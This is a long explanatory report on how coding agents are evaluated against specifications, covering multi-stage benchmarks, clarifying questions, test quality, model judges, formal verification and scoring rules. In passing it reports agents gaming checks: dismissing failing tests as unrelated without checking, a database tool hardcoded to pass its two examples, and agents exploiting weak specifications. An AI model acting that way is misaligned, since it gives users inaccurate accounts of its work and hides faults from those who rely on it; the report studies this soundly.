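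The larger problem is that agents missed the earlier error in 94.9 percent of FeatureArc stages that followed a failure. In the 50 stages where an agent did notice the error, it repaired it 34 times. Agents' own tests were little help. Of the 713 stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the agent's tests passing, only 24.5 percent had the new behaviour right. Failing tests often made no difference, because agents usually dismissed the failures as unrelated to their work. They did this 321 times and checked the claim against the original code only 23 times.

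FeatureLoop shows that inadequate testing is one reason for this. In 75.3 percent of the failed runs, the agent had not checked the relevant behaviour as a user would experience it, or had tested a substitute for it. One agent tested an internal function for merging data and found that it worked, but the live service was still using the old code.

Even brief outside feedback helps agents. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to fix their work on the request. Chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent on average, and mistakes that were fixed no longer harmed later requests. This means users benefit more from trying out each change before asking for the next than from a thorough check at the end.

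### How common is requirement drift?

The three benchmarks give very different figures for broken requirements, mainly because they count different things.

| Benchmark | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureLoop | Requirements that once passed and failed a later check | 11.4% |
| FeatureLoop | Failed runs whose main cause was breaking earlier behaviour | 4.9% |
| FeatureArc | Runs that implemented every stage's new behaviour but failed the final test of the feature | 7.3% |
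| FeatureArc | Runs with a working new feature that broke the project's original behaviour | 3.3% |
| BOBA | Attempts in which any of 20 requests broke a passing test, even if the agent later repaired it | 23–43%, depending on the model |

BOBA's figure is high partly because its chains are long. If breakages were independent, a rate of 23 percent over 20 requests would mean that about 1.3 percent of requests break something, and a rate of 43 percent would mean about 2.8 percent. FeatureArc includes only runs in which the agent got the new behaviour right, and these are mostly short tasks, which partly explains its low figures.

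Findings also differ on whether drift is a leading cause of failure. In FeatureLoop, drift was the main cause of only 13 of 263 failed runs. Far more failed because the new behaviour was wrong, the program no longer ran, or the new code wasn't connected to what the user sees. But Cuadron and Gupta found that, for nine of their ten models, requests failed most often because the model broke behaviour unrelated to the request. They consider this result only indicative, because an AI judge assigned the causes and no person checked them.

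Both findings could be right. FeatureArc's stages are hard, and agents failed more than a third of the first ones, so wrong new behaviour is the main cause of failure there. BOBA's requests are easier, and a typical request has two tests for new behaviour and about 45 for existing behaviour. An agent that nearly always gets the new behaviour right will fail mostly by breaking existing behaviour. If this explanation is correct, drift will account for a growing share of failures as agents improve, even if it becomes rarer.

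Drift also varies widely between models. GPT-6 Astra kept all 57 of the requirements that FeatureLoop could track in its runs, while Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In NextChat, a chat application, Grok repaired the first stage after a correction but then introduced an error that broke the program. It added features through four more stages without removing the error and finished with one of six requirements met.

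Repairs cause some of the drift. In BOBA, telling agents that verification had failed led to more completed chains, but the share of chains in which a working test broke also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Correcting an agent is therefore safer when someone also rechecks what worked before.

### Requirements that the user never stated

Agents sometimes implement a requirement before the user asks for it. Feng and colleagues examined the 147 groups of requirements that FeatureLoop introduces after the first stage. Only 16 followed closely enough from earlier requests that an agent could implement them early with little risk of guessing wrong. Agents had already implemented these in 24.6 percent of cases. Another 85 groups depended on information the agent didn't yet have, and agents anticipated them in 1 of 956 cases. An agent that has to deliver in one go therefore needs to ask the user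 for such information.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps coding agents to ask about requirements. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance platform, for which clients paid at least $4,000 each. The agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, an AI model that knows the full requirements. Another AI model checks the client's answers for accuracy. The agent decides when it has asked enough and then builds the software without further help.

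Li and colleagues score understanding and implementation separately. When the questioning ends, they save the conversation and start two independent runs from it:

- In one run, the agent builds the software. The task counts as solved only if every acceptance test passes.
- In the other run, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants. An AI judge gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

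The runs must be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. Asking which cancellations qualify for a refund, for example, tells the agent that some don't.

GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, scoring 87.5 percent for understanding and solving 67 percent of the tasks. Li and colleagues tested two cheaper models under three conditions to find out what the questions contributed.

| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna: understanding | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks solved | GLM-5.3 Flash: understanding | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks solved |
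|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 41.4% | 6% | 35.1% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 71.8% | 49% | 73.2% | 39% |
| All requirements | 93.1% | 75% | 96.2% | 71% |

Asking clarifying questions closed 62 percent of the gap between results with the incomplete request and results with the full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash. Even with the full requirements, Luna failed 25 percent of the tasks and Flash failed 29 percent, because of errors in implementation.

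Asking questions probably helps more here than in ordinary work, because the missing information includes how the acceptance tests will start the software and which input and output formats they require. An agent that doesn't ask may build something useful that the tests can't run, whereas a human client could often cope with an unexpected format.

Agents also stopped asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents still gave wrong answers about 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that had been fully explained. For 6 to 8 percent of all requirements, the agent described the behaviour correctly but delivered software that failed the tests for it.

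The two cheaper models solved 26 and 13 percent of the tasks when they could keep asking questions while they wrote code, compared with 49 and 39 percent when they asked everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers mid-task may get mixed up with the agent's earlier assumptions. In FeatureLoop, agents did better when requirements arrived during the work, but the user supplied every requirement without being asked. In SWE-Clar, an agent that started coding too soon could miss some requirements altogether.

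### Users who change their minds

All four benchmarks fix the final requirements in advance, but real users often decide what they want only after seeing a first version. The accountant might open the first export, realise a summary by product would be more useful, and drop half of the original request. Another agent's export might have prompted a different idea.

FeatureLoop adapts its messages to the agent's work, but only within a script. It skips requests that the software already meets and reports only faults that are present. The final requirements never change, and none is withdrawn.

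FeatureArc and BOBA are more realistic in one respect, because their changes come from developers who had used earlier versions of the software. Some changes in BOBA also reverse earlier ones. By the end of a chain, about a quarter of the earlier tests for new behaviour no longer apply because the developers later changed that behaviour. These tests are excluded from grading, so an agent isn't penalised for following the newer request. However, the developers were responding to their own software, not the agent's.

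Data from real use suggest that scripted additions cover much of what users ask for. Wang and colleagues report on 8,728 programming sessions at Tencent, of which 43.5 percent included a follow-up message. The first follow-up added a constraint in 30 percent of these, clarified a requirement in another 20 percent, and asked for more functionality in 18 percent. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. These figures don't show how often users reversed an earlier decision.

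It isn't clear whether scripts make agents look better or worse than real users would. A real user might be happy with a result that a test rejects, or explain a fault with a screenshot and keep helping after two failed repairs. But a real user may also contradict an earlier request without noticing, which FeatureLoop's script never does. Letting users respond freely would test this, but each agent would then face different requirements, and it would be harder to tell whether an agent did well because it was better or because its user was easier to satisfy.

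## How can one check whether software meets its specification?

There are four main methods: acceptance tests, grading by a person or model against a list of criteria, trials of the finished product on unseen cases, and formal verification. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee and now takes little effort for small programs. But all four check only written requirements, and their results can mislead if a requirement is written incorrectly.

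### Acceptance tests and how to test them

An acceptance test checks behaviour that a user can see. The tester picks a requirement, chooses a situation where it applies, decides what the user should see, and runs the software. For the branch check in the shop example, the tester could create two branches with three orders each, log in as an employee of the first branch, and check that the export contains exactly that branch's three orders. The test doesn't depend on how the developer named or arranged the code, so it avoids the fault that made the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified unfair.

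Passing a test shows that the software behaved correctly in the situation tried, provided the test is right. Testers can find overly strict tests by running them on several correct solutions by different people or agents. If a correct solution fails a test, the test requires something that the specification doesn't. Running the shop's test for the exact phrase "No orders found" on delivery C, which used different wording to report an empty month, would have shown that the test was too strict.

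Testers find weak tests by breaking the software on purpose and running the tests again. Each broken version is called a mutant. If every test still passes after somebody deletes the branch check, no test covers the requirement for that check.

Testers need both checks. A test that accepts everything never fails a correct solution, and a test that rejects everything catches every mutant.

### How well do agents' tests separate correct from incorrect patches?

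*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to tests written by coding agents. Its benchmark has 619 tasks from three existing benchmarks and 82,579 patches that agents had submitted for those tasks. On average, each task has 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. An agent reads the issue and writes tests for it. The researchers then run those tests on the faulty program, the reference patch and every other patch.

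The table gives the results for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Tests fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks without a single error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 6.0 |

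The last column is a very strict measure, because a task fails if its tests misclassify even one of more than 130 patches. Tests that classified each patch correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, would classify every patch correctly on only about 7 percent of tasks (0.98^133 ≈ 0.07). The columns for incorrect and correct patches better indicate how the tests would perform in practice.

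Suppose half of an agent's patches are correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests judge them at the average rates in the table. Of 100 patches, the tests accept 25 of the 50 correct ones and at most 6 of the 50 incorrect ones. At least 81 percent of the accepted patches are then correct, up from 50 percent without the tests, but the tests also reject half of the correct patches. The same tests are much less useful for checking a weaker agent. If only 20 of the 100 patches are correct, as few as 52 percent of the accepted patches could be correct.

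Some of the errors are disagreements about what the software should do. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't, so it accepted a patch that fails the official tests. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which made it reject a patch that the official tests accept. The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses or what should happen when the setting is empty.

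Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so faults in those tests affect the results. However, they removed tasks whose tests looked weak or too narrow. They also removed tasks that were easy for most agents, so the error rates apply to difficult issues. The study didn't measure acceptance tests written by people.

Acceptance tests are easy to rerun, but checking the tests themselves this thoroughly is hard. Evaluating the tests from a single model took about 84,000 runs, and most projects have only one correct solution to run them against.

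### Lists of criteria

Some requirements, such as "the change removes the old function and everything that only it used", are hard to turn into a test. An evaluator can write these as yes-or-no criteria before seeing any solution. A person or an AI model then decides whether the delivered software meets each one. Usually some criteria are mandatory, and a solution passes only if it meets all of those.

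Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, combined such lists with tests and mutants. Their benchmark has 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. In 90 of these, the agent writes tests for existing code. To pass, it must meet three conditions:

1. The agent's list of the tests it added is accurate.
2. The tests pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replace the code under test with an empty or trivial version.
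3. The tests meet every mandatory criterion, most of which name situations that they must cover.

One task asked for tests of a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. The mutant did nothing and always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the function had already seen, for which the working version also returns 0 and changes nothing, so the test passed on both versions. The reference solution used unread messages, which the working function marks as read but the mutant leaves unread.

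Removing a whole function is a crude way to check tests. In the shop example, almost any test would detect an export that produces no file, but only a specific test would detect a missing branch check. The mandatory criteria cover part of what the mutation check misses. All eight models in the main comparison met these criteria less often than they passed the mutation check, by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

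The gap was larger in the 70 refactoring tasks, where the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60 to 80 percent of these if judged by tests alone. Their results on the mandatory criteria were about 15 to 40 points lower, largely because they left the reorganisation half done or kept obsolete code, faults that the tests did not detect. GPT-5.4 did best over all the tasks, with 43.5 percent. Newer models would probably score higher.

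Like tests, criteria can be too strict. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE Atlas, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

### How often do model judges agree with experts?

Grading by hand is slow, so most of these benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. Researchers often measure its agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

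*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, two people agreed on 89.6 percent of 852 verdicts. They would have agreed on about 58 percent by chance, so kappa was (0.896 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584) = 0.75.

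A single model verdict matched a person's verdict 89.9 percent of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. In SWE Atlas, agreement between people and three model judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 over 200 verdicts. When the criteria are specific, model judges can therefore agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the judge has to decide whether a whole patch is valid. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study in which a model judged 115 patches for bugs in Google's internal code, using criteria that developers had refined. Where all the human raters agreed, the model recognised 94 percent of the valid patches, but one in five of the patches it called valid was not. Its verdicts were less reliable where the raters disagreed.

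Small error rates also add up over a long list of criteria. Suppose a solution meets all ten mandatory criteria, but the judge wrongly fails each with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, the solution passes only 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). In practice, a judge's errors probably cluster in a few difficult solutions, which would make the overall pass rate for correct solutions higher than this.

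According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), model judges' decisions about code also depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only when the same version of the same judge produced them. Their judge gave the same verdict five times in a row on 99.2 percent of the criteria, but a consistent judge can still repeat a mistake.

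### Criteria from product requirement documents

Companies often describe the software they want in a product requirement document, which is a natural source of criteria for checking the result. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) introduced PRDBench, which gives an agent such a document and grades the project it builds. According to *From Skills to Talent* (2026), the benchmark has 50 projects from more than 20 fields, each with detailed test plans and scripts. A model trained to do the grading agreed with people on more than 90 percent of verdicts, but only where the document specified how the software receives input and returns output.

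*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) presents PACE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing company software. Experts checked the 750 criteria for its 43 tasks, and the automatic evaluator's verdicts matched a separate expert consensus 95.2 percent of the time. The best of 11 combinations of model and agent program fully completed only 6 of the 43 tasks (14.0 percent).

The software may still have been mostly correct despite that result. With about 17 criteria per task, an agent could meet 89 percent of all criteria and still complete only 14 percent of the tasks. The share of tasks completed measures how often a user would get everything, while the share of criteria met indicates how much work remains.

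Criteria can also reflect who the user is. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) graded whether the agent completed the programming task and, separately, whether it met requirements that followed from a fictional user's circumstances. One user is a shop owner who can't install software. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied both in 48 percent of 100 tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that a weaker model could solve only without the personal requirements, so ordinary requests may be easier. They note that meeting these criteria doesn't show that a real person would be satisfied.

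### Using the finished product on unseen cases

The accountant could also check the export by using it next month, on orders that neither the agent nor the test writer had seen. This can reveal whether the software works only on the examples in the request. Repeated use is even more important when the software contains an AI model, because it may produce a different result each time it runs.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested software of this kind. Coding agents had to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers and one that answers questions about a database. In 20 of the 25 tasks, the procedure was as follows:

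1. The coding agent receives the written requirements and two example cases. It can submit its work several times and gets feedback on those two cases.
2. The researchers freeze the result. For a new product, this is the final state of the agent's workspace. For an extension, it is the last accepted submission.
3. They run it on six new cases, which include stated requirements that the examples leave out.
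4. A run that crashes, takes too long or produces no usable result scores zero. A model judge grades the others from 0 to 100 against a list of criteria.

The best coding agents averaged 19.1 points when they built a product from scratch and 31.6 when they extended an existing one. Eleven of the products built from scratch scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. Qwen3.6 built a database tool that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. The tool scored 96 on the examples and failed all six unseen cases.

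Of the 270 unseen runs of new products that the researchers analysed, 58 percent failed before any grading, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. The judge's leniency or strictness therefore can't explain most of these low scores. Reading the code would not have revealed the problem. When a model judge graded the source code without running it, products that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 points and the others averaged 45.8. These averages exclude Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.

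The study also shows that one successful run is weak evidence that software meets its specification. In a separate set of tasks, the researchers tested an unchanged office assistant five times on the same 40 cases, and its average score ranged from 21 to 68. Results also varied when a coding agent repeated the same job. GPT-5.6 Sol extended a tutoring program three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

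A short calculation gives an idea of how many runs a user needs. If a product works in a share *r* of all runs, it passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability *r*^*n*:

- A product that works half the time passes a single run with probability 0.5.
- A product that works 61 percent of the time still passes six runs in a row with probability 0.05.
- A user who wants to rule out a success rate below 95 percent, with the same 5 percent risk of error, needs 59 successful runs without a failure (0.95^59 = 0.05).

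These figures apply only if the test cases resemble those the product will handle in use. Rerunning ordinary software like the shop's export on the same month's data adds little information, so the user needs to test it on different months and branches.

Such trials take a lot of time and computation. In AgentSWE, a coding agent had up to eight hours to build a new product, each unseen case could take ten minutes, and many runs required further model calls for grading. Wang and colleagues built most of the products in their main comparison only once per coding agent, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better. The model used as a judge also came from the same family as at least one of the agents it graded. The comparison included none of the GPT-6 models, which may do considerably better.

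### Formal verification and a sorting example

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of examples, so it can cover every possible input, which tests and trials can't. As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, verified code has three parts: the program, a specification in precise mathematical language, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A computer checks the proof. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

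The guarantee is only as good as the specification. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. Formally, for all positions *i* < *j*,

output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

If a specification requires only that the output list be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order. A very short proof can correctly show that this program meets the specification, even though the program is useless.

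The specification must therefore also say that the output has the same elements as the input. Even this requirement is easy to state incorrectly. The table shows four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | Same length | Contains the same values | Each value appears equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
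| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third output meets the first three conditions but is missing a 3 and has an extra 1. The right specification requires the output to be in order and every value to appear as often in the output as in the input. These two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers.

The shop's branch check has the same problem. "Every order in the export belongs to the user's branch" is a precise requirement, but an export that is always empty meets it. The specification must also require the export to contain every order for that branch and month.

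### AI-written proofs in 2026

Until recently, writing the proof was the hard part. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which nine models together solved 25.4 percent of the 189 small Lean programming problems in VERINA.

*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has since proved 188 of the 189 VERINA tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an openly available model, and shown that the last can't be proved as written because its statement omits a necessary condition. The model was given the program and the specification and wrote only the proof. In the earlier evaluation, models also had to write the program, according to a comparison in *P³* (2026), so not all of the improvement comes from better models. On AlgoVeri's 77 classical algorithms, however, Eureka wrote both the programs and the proofs and completed every task.

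At the model's list prices, a VERINA task cost about 6 cents on average and an AlgoVeri task about 9 cents, including failed attempts. Half of the solved VERINA tasks took less than 19 minutes, and half of the solved AlgoVeri tasks took less than 49 minutes.

VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in the language Rust, shows what remains difficult. When its makers published it in May 2026, the best model was GPT-5.5, which had these success rates with one attempt per task:

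| What the model had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The program, from a description | 92.2% |
| The specification, from a description | 48.3% |
| The proof, from the program and specification | 14.0% |
| All three, from a description | 5.3% |

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,007 problems in October, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The results aren't directly comparable with the 14.0 percent, because Opus 5.5 could revise each proof and worked in Lean with a tool made by the researchers' own company. But proof writing is no longer the main obstacle for programs of this size.

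The result may not hold for large applications. Most verified programs in these benchmarks are short and self-contained, whereas the shop's export depends on a database, a login system and a web server. Ordinary code also needs to be translated into the proof language first, and *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that an AI model can change the program's meaning when translating it. The tool by Serbanuta et al. translates code mechanically instead.

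 They ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same results as with the originals every time.

### When the specification is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 verified-programming problems with human-written specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's makers accepted every finding. The descriptions of another 13 problems had more than one reasonable reading.

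CLEVER also asks models to write their own specification and prove that it is equivalent to the reference. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that the audit considered valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others failed because the reference was wrong or followed a different reading of the problem. The method can also accept bad specifications, because the model's version and the reference count as equivalent if no program can satisfy either of them.

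Trying to prove a program correct reveals some specification errors, such as the missing condition in VERINA. It does not reveal when a specification is too weak, because a weak specification is easier to meet. An agent that has to write both the program and the proof could exploit that weakness, as agents do when they game tests.

VeriContest deals with this by testing the specifications themselves. A correct specification must accept known correct results and reject deliberately altered ones. For the sorting example, an evaluator could pair the input [3, 1, 3] with an empty output. The specification that requires only that the output be in order would accept this pair, so the evaluator would find the flaw before anyone writes a proof.

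### Comparing the four methods

The error figures in this table come from different tasks and measure different things, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What a pass shows | An example of its errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | The software behaved correctly in the situations tried | GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches | Writing and checking the tests |
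| Graded criteria | A judge found every listed property | Two people disagreed on about one verdict in ten | Expert time to write the criteria |
| Trials on unseen cases | The product worked on new inputs | The same assistant scored between 21 and 68 | Many runs, each of which needs grading |
| Formal verification | The program meets the formal specification for every input it covers | Half of CLEVER's specifications had arguable errors | Writing the right specification |

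The methods suit different requirements. An acceptance test is enough to check the export's column names. The branch check is better suited to proof, since a single failure would expose customers' orders, although the proof would have to assume that the database and login system work. The ten-second limit needs a trial on realistic hardware, because proofs like those in VERINA cover results, not speed. Checking whether the code follows the project's conventions requires criteria or a maintainer's review.

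None of the methods can find a requirement that nobody has thought of. The accountant never mentioned the cancelled orders, so no test, criterion or theorem will cover them. A trial might reveal the problem, but only if the accountant looks at the result and notices it.

Tests and proofs also can't show which of two reasonable readings of a request the user intended, so someone has to ask. The Caddy issue didn't specify what should happen when the setting is empty, and more tests or a proof would only enforce whichever answer the evaluator had chosen.

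Requirements about the future are equally hard to check at delivery. A reviewer can judge that code looks easy to change, but the evidence comes later, when another developer has to change it.

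## What would an evaluation based on the specification have to include?

The evaluator would have to judge the delivered software against a numbered list of requirements, keep the evidence for every verdict, and report what the work cost. Published standards already explain how to write requirements, how to link them to tests and which qualities to consider. Research on coding agents supplies most of the other parts, including several scoring rules. No single standard or benchmark combines all the parts, so the complete design and its scorecard are a synthesis that nobody has tested in practice.

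### A numbered list of clear requirements

The evaluator numbers each requirement and records its source, such as the user's request, an answer to a question or a convention visible elsewhere in the software. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule on requirements in the agency's software engineering handbook, recommends numbers that show which requirement each one came from. If the shop's branch check is requirement 5, then 5.1 could cover employees who work at two branches.

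The evaluator then checks the wording before anyone sees a solution. The requirements standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, has separate clauses on the characteristics of a good requirement and of a good set of requirements. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists nine characteristics for a single requirement, including that it should state only one thing, have only one possible interpretation, be feasible, and be verifiable. The guide also has 42 rules on wording and structure, and the table applies four of them to the accountant's export.

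| Weak wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The export is efficient. | Vague term | An export of 50,000 orders finishes within ten seconds. |
| The file has the agreed column names and handles commas. | Two requirements in one | One requirement for the names and another for the commas |
| Where possible, users see only their own branch's orders. | Escape clause | Users can export only the orders of their own branch. |
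| The export calls the function `fetch_orders`. | Prescribes a solution without a reason | The export applies the same branch check as the other screens. |

The score depends on how finely the evaluator divides the list of requirements. Delivery A in the shop example met 4 of 6 requirements, or 67 percent. If the evaluator had written a separate requirement for each of the ten column names, the same software would have met 13 of 15, or 87 percent. Two fulfilment percentages are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list.

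### Links between requirements and evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 describes a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the need behind it or to the parts of the system that implement it. NASA requires links in both directions and extends them to tests and known faults. If the test cell beside a requirement is empty, no test covers that requirement. If a test or piece of code doesn't trace back to any requirement, either it is unnecessary or the list of requirements is incomplete.

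For the shop's five original tests, part of the matrix would look like this:

| Requirement | Source | Tests | What the matrix reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. A comma in a name does not shift the columns | Request | One | No gap |
| 4. An empty month gives an error message and no file | Request | Two | One test demands an exact phrase that no requirement mentions |
| 5. Users can export only their own branch's orders | The other screens | None | Missing test |
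| 6. A large export finishes within ten seconds | Request | None | Missing test |

Anyone filling in the matrix before the agents started work would have found the gaps that let delivery A pass and the exact phrase that made delivery C fail.

A link shows only that a test exists, so the evaluator still has to break the software on purpose and check whether the test fails. Tracing also misses some surplus code. For example, Delivery A's duplicate database query traces to a real requirement, even though the project already had a query that met it.

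### Quality requirements and old behaviour

The international standard for product quality, ISO/IEC 25010, divides quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. One of its listed uses is checking whether requirements are comprehensive. For each characteristic, an evaluator can either write a requirement or note why none applies. For the export, the branch check is a security requirement, the ten-second limit is a performance requirement, and being able to open the file in the accountant's spreadsheet program is a compatibility requirement.

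*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai et al., 2026) provides evidence that such requirements matter to experienced engineers. Engineers at staff level (a senior rank) or above wrote the benchmark's 60 tasks and marked 374 of its 1,287 criteria as mandatory. Of these mandatory criteria, 54 percent concern something other than whether the requested function works. For example, an agent might have to warn the user about a risk or report accurately what it had tested.

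The evaluator should also keep every check that passes and rerun it after each later change, removing a check only when the user withdraws the requirement it tests. Some ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks apply a strict version of this rule, giving a score of zero to any agent that breaks or edits the project's own tests.

### A later change request

Static analysis and a reviewer's opinion give only indirect evidence of maintainability. A more direct test is to request the same change to every solution after delivery, such as adding a column for sales tax, and have somebody new make it in each one. The evaluator records how long the change takes, whether the new column works and whether anything else breaks. The agent that wrote the original code must not have access to the request in advance, or it could design the code around that one change.

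This component adapts the trial by Borg and colleagues, which needed many developers and still had little chance of detecting a small difference. A company judging one delivery would learn only whether the change was unusually difficult. It could have a coding agent make the same change many times more cheaply, but code that an agent can easily extend may still confuse a person.

### A record of help, time and cost

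One agent can take much longer than another to deliver equally good software. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but a typical run took 80 minutes with Opus and 36 minutes with Astra.

The evaluation would also have to report the number of attempts. Each model tried every task five times. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 of the 100 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Opus may therefore suit a user who can check several attempts and pick the best, while Astra may suit one who needs the first attempt to be right. The record of human help would have to include the time spent choosing among attempts, as well as corrections, reviews and answers to the agent's questions.

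A benchmark that allows no help can't measure how well an agent uses help. In *sudo L7*, an agent can ask for clarification only in its final report, which ends the attempt.

### Should a solution meet every requirement or only most of them?

Giving credit only when a solution meets every requirement shows clearly whether the user got what they asked for, but it can hide large differences between unfinished solutions. Four of the seven models on ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit in only 1.0 to 3.8 percent of runs. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2 and 40.0 percent, and one of them scored clearly higher than the others.

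Unfinished work also provides information about an agent's ability. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) scored patches against lists of criteria without running them. When one patch passed a task's tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83 percent of the time. Ranking AI systems using only their failed patches produced almost the same order as ranking them by pass rate. However, the researchers warn that this validation does not establish what an absolute score means, so a score of 0.8 does not prove that a patch meets 80 percent of its requirements.

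The weakness of a fraction is that good work on small matters can make up for a serious fault. Benchmarks therefore make some criteria mandatory. ExpertCrowd-SWE calculates the score of a run as follows, where *w* is the weight of each criterion, *c* is its score from 0 to 1, and *k* is a cap such as 0.60:

- If a gate fails, the score is 0. A gate is a condition that the agent must meet before any other work counts.
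- If a blocker fails but no gate does, the score is the smaller of Σ*wc* and *k*.
- Otherwise, the score is Σ*wc*.

Suppose a solution has a weighted score of 0.85 and fails one mandatory condition. Its result depends on the rule.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted fraction only | 0.85 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, if the condition is a blocker with a cap of 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, if the condition is a gate | 0 |
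| FrontierCode, if the condition is a blocker | 0 |
| *sudo L7*, if the condition is mandatory | Fail |

A cap keeps some partial credit, but it treats a solution with a score of 0.95 the same as one with 0.60 if both fail a blocker. A zero discards all information about the rest of the work. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, blockers lowered the score in 7.8 percent of runs and gates in 2.3 percent, but the models would have ranked in the same order without them. The choice between a cap and a zero matters far more to somebody deciding whether to release a particular program.

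For that decision, the evaluator should report the fraction and the results for the mandatory requirements separately. It also helps to store a verdict for every requirement, as Heiner and colleagues do, so that anyone with the verdicts can apply a different rule later. Their AI grader never sees which criteria are mandatory, so a criterion's importance can't influence its verdict.

### A worked scorecard

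Suppose the shop orders a larger program for importing and managing orders, with 20 requirements. The evaluator finds that the program meets 15 and violates 3. Two remain undecided, one because the request has two reasonable readings and the other because the evaluator lacks suitable hardware for a speed test.

If both undecided requirements are violated, fulfilment is 15 / 20 = 75 percent. If both are met, it is 17 / 20 = 85 percent. The evaluator should report this range and list the undecided requirements, so that the shop knows what to clarify or test. Leaving out the undecided requirements would give 15 / 18 = 83 percent, which assumes that they are as likely to be met as the others. But requirements that are hard to check may also be hard to meet. All-or-nothing success is zero in any case, because three requirements are certainly violated.

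The table uses invented figures to compare two versions of the delivery that differ in only one of the three violations. In the first version, the program shows dates in the wrong format. In the second, cancelling an import deletes existing orders.

| | Wrong date format | Lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| Met, violated, undecided | 15, 3, 2 | 15, 3, 2 |
| Fulfilment | 75–85% | 75–85% |
| All 20 requirements met | No | No |
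| Mandatory requirements met | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
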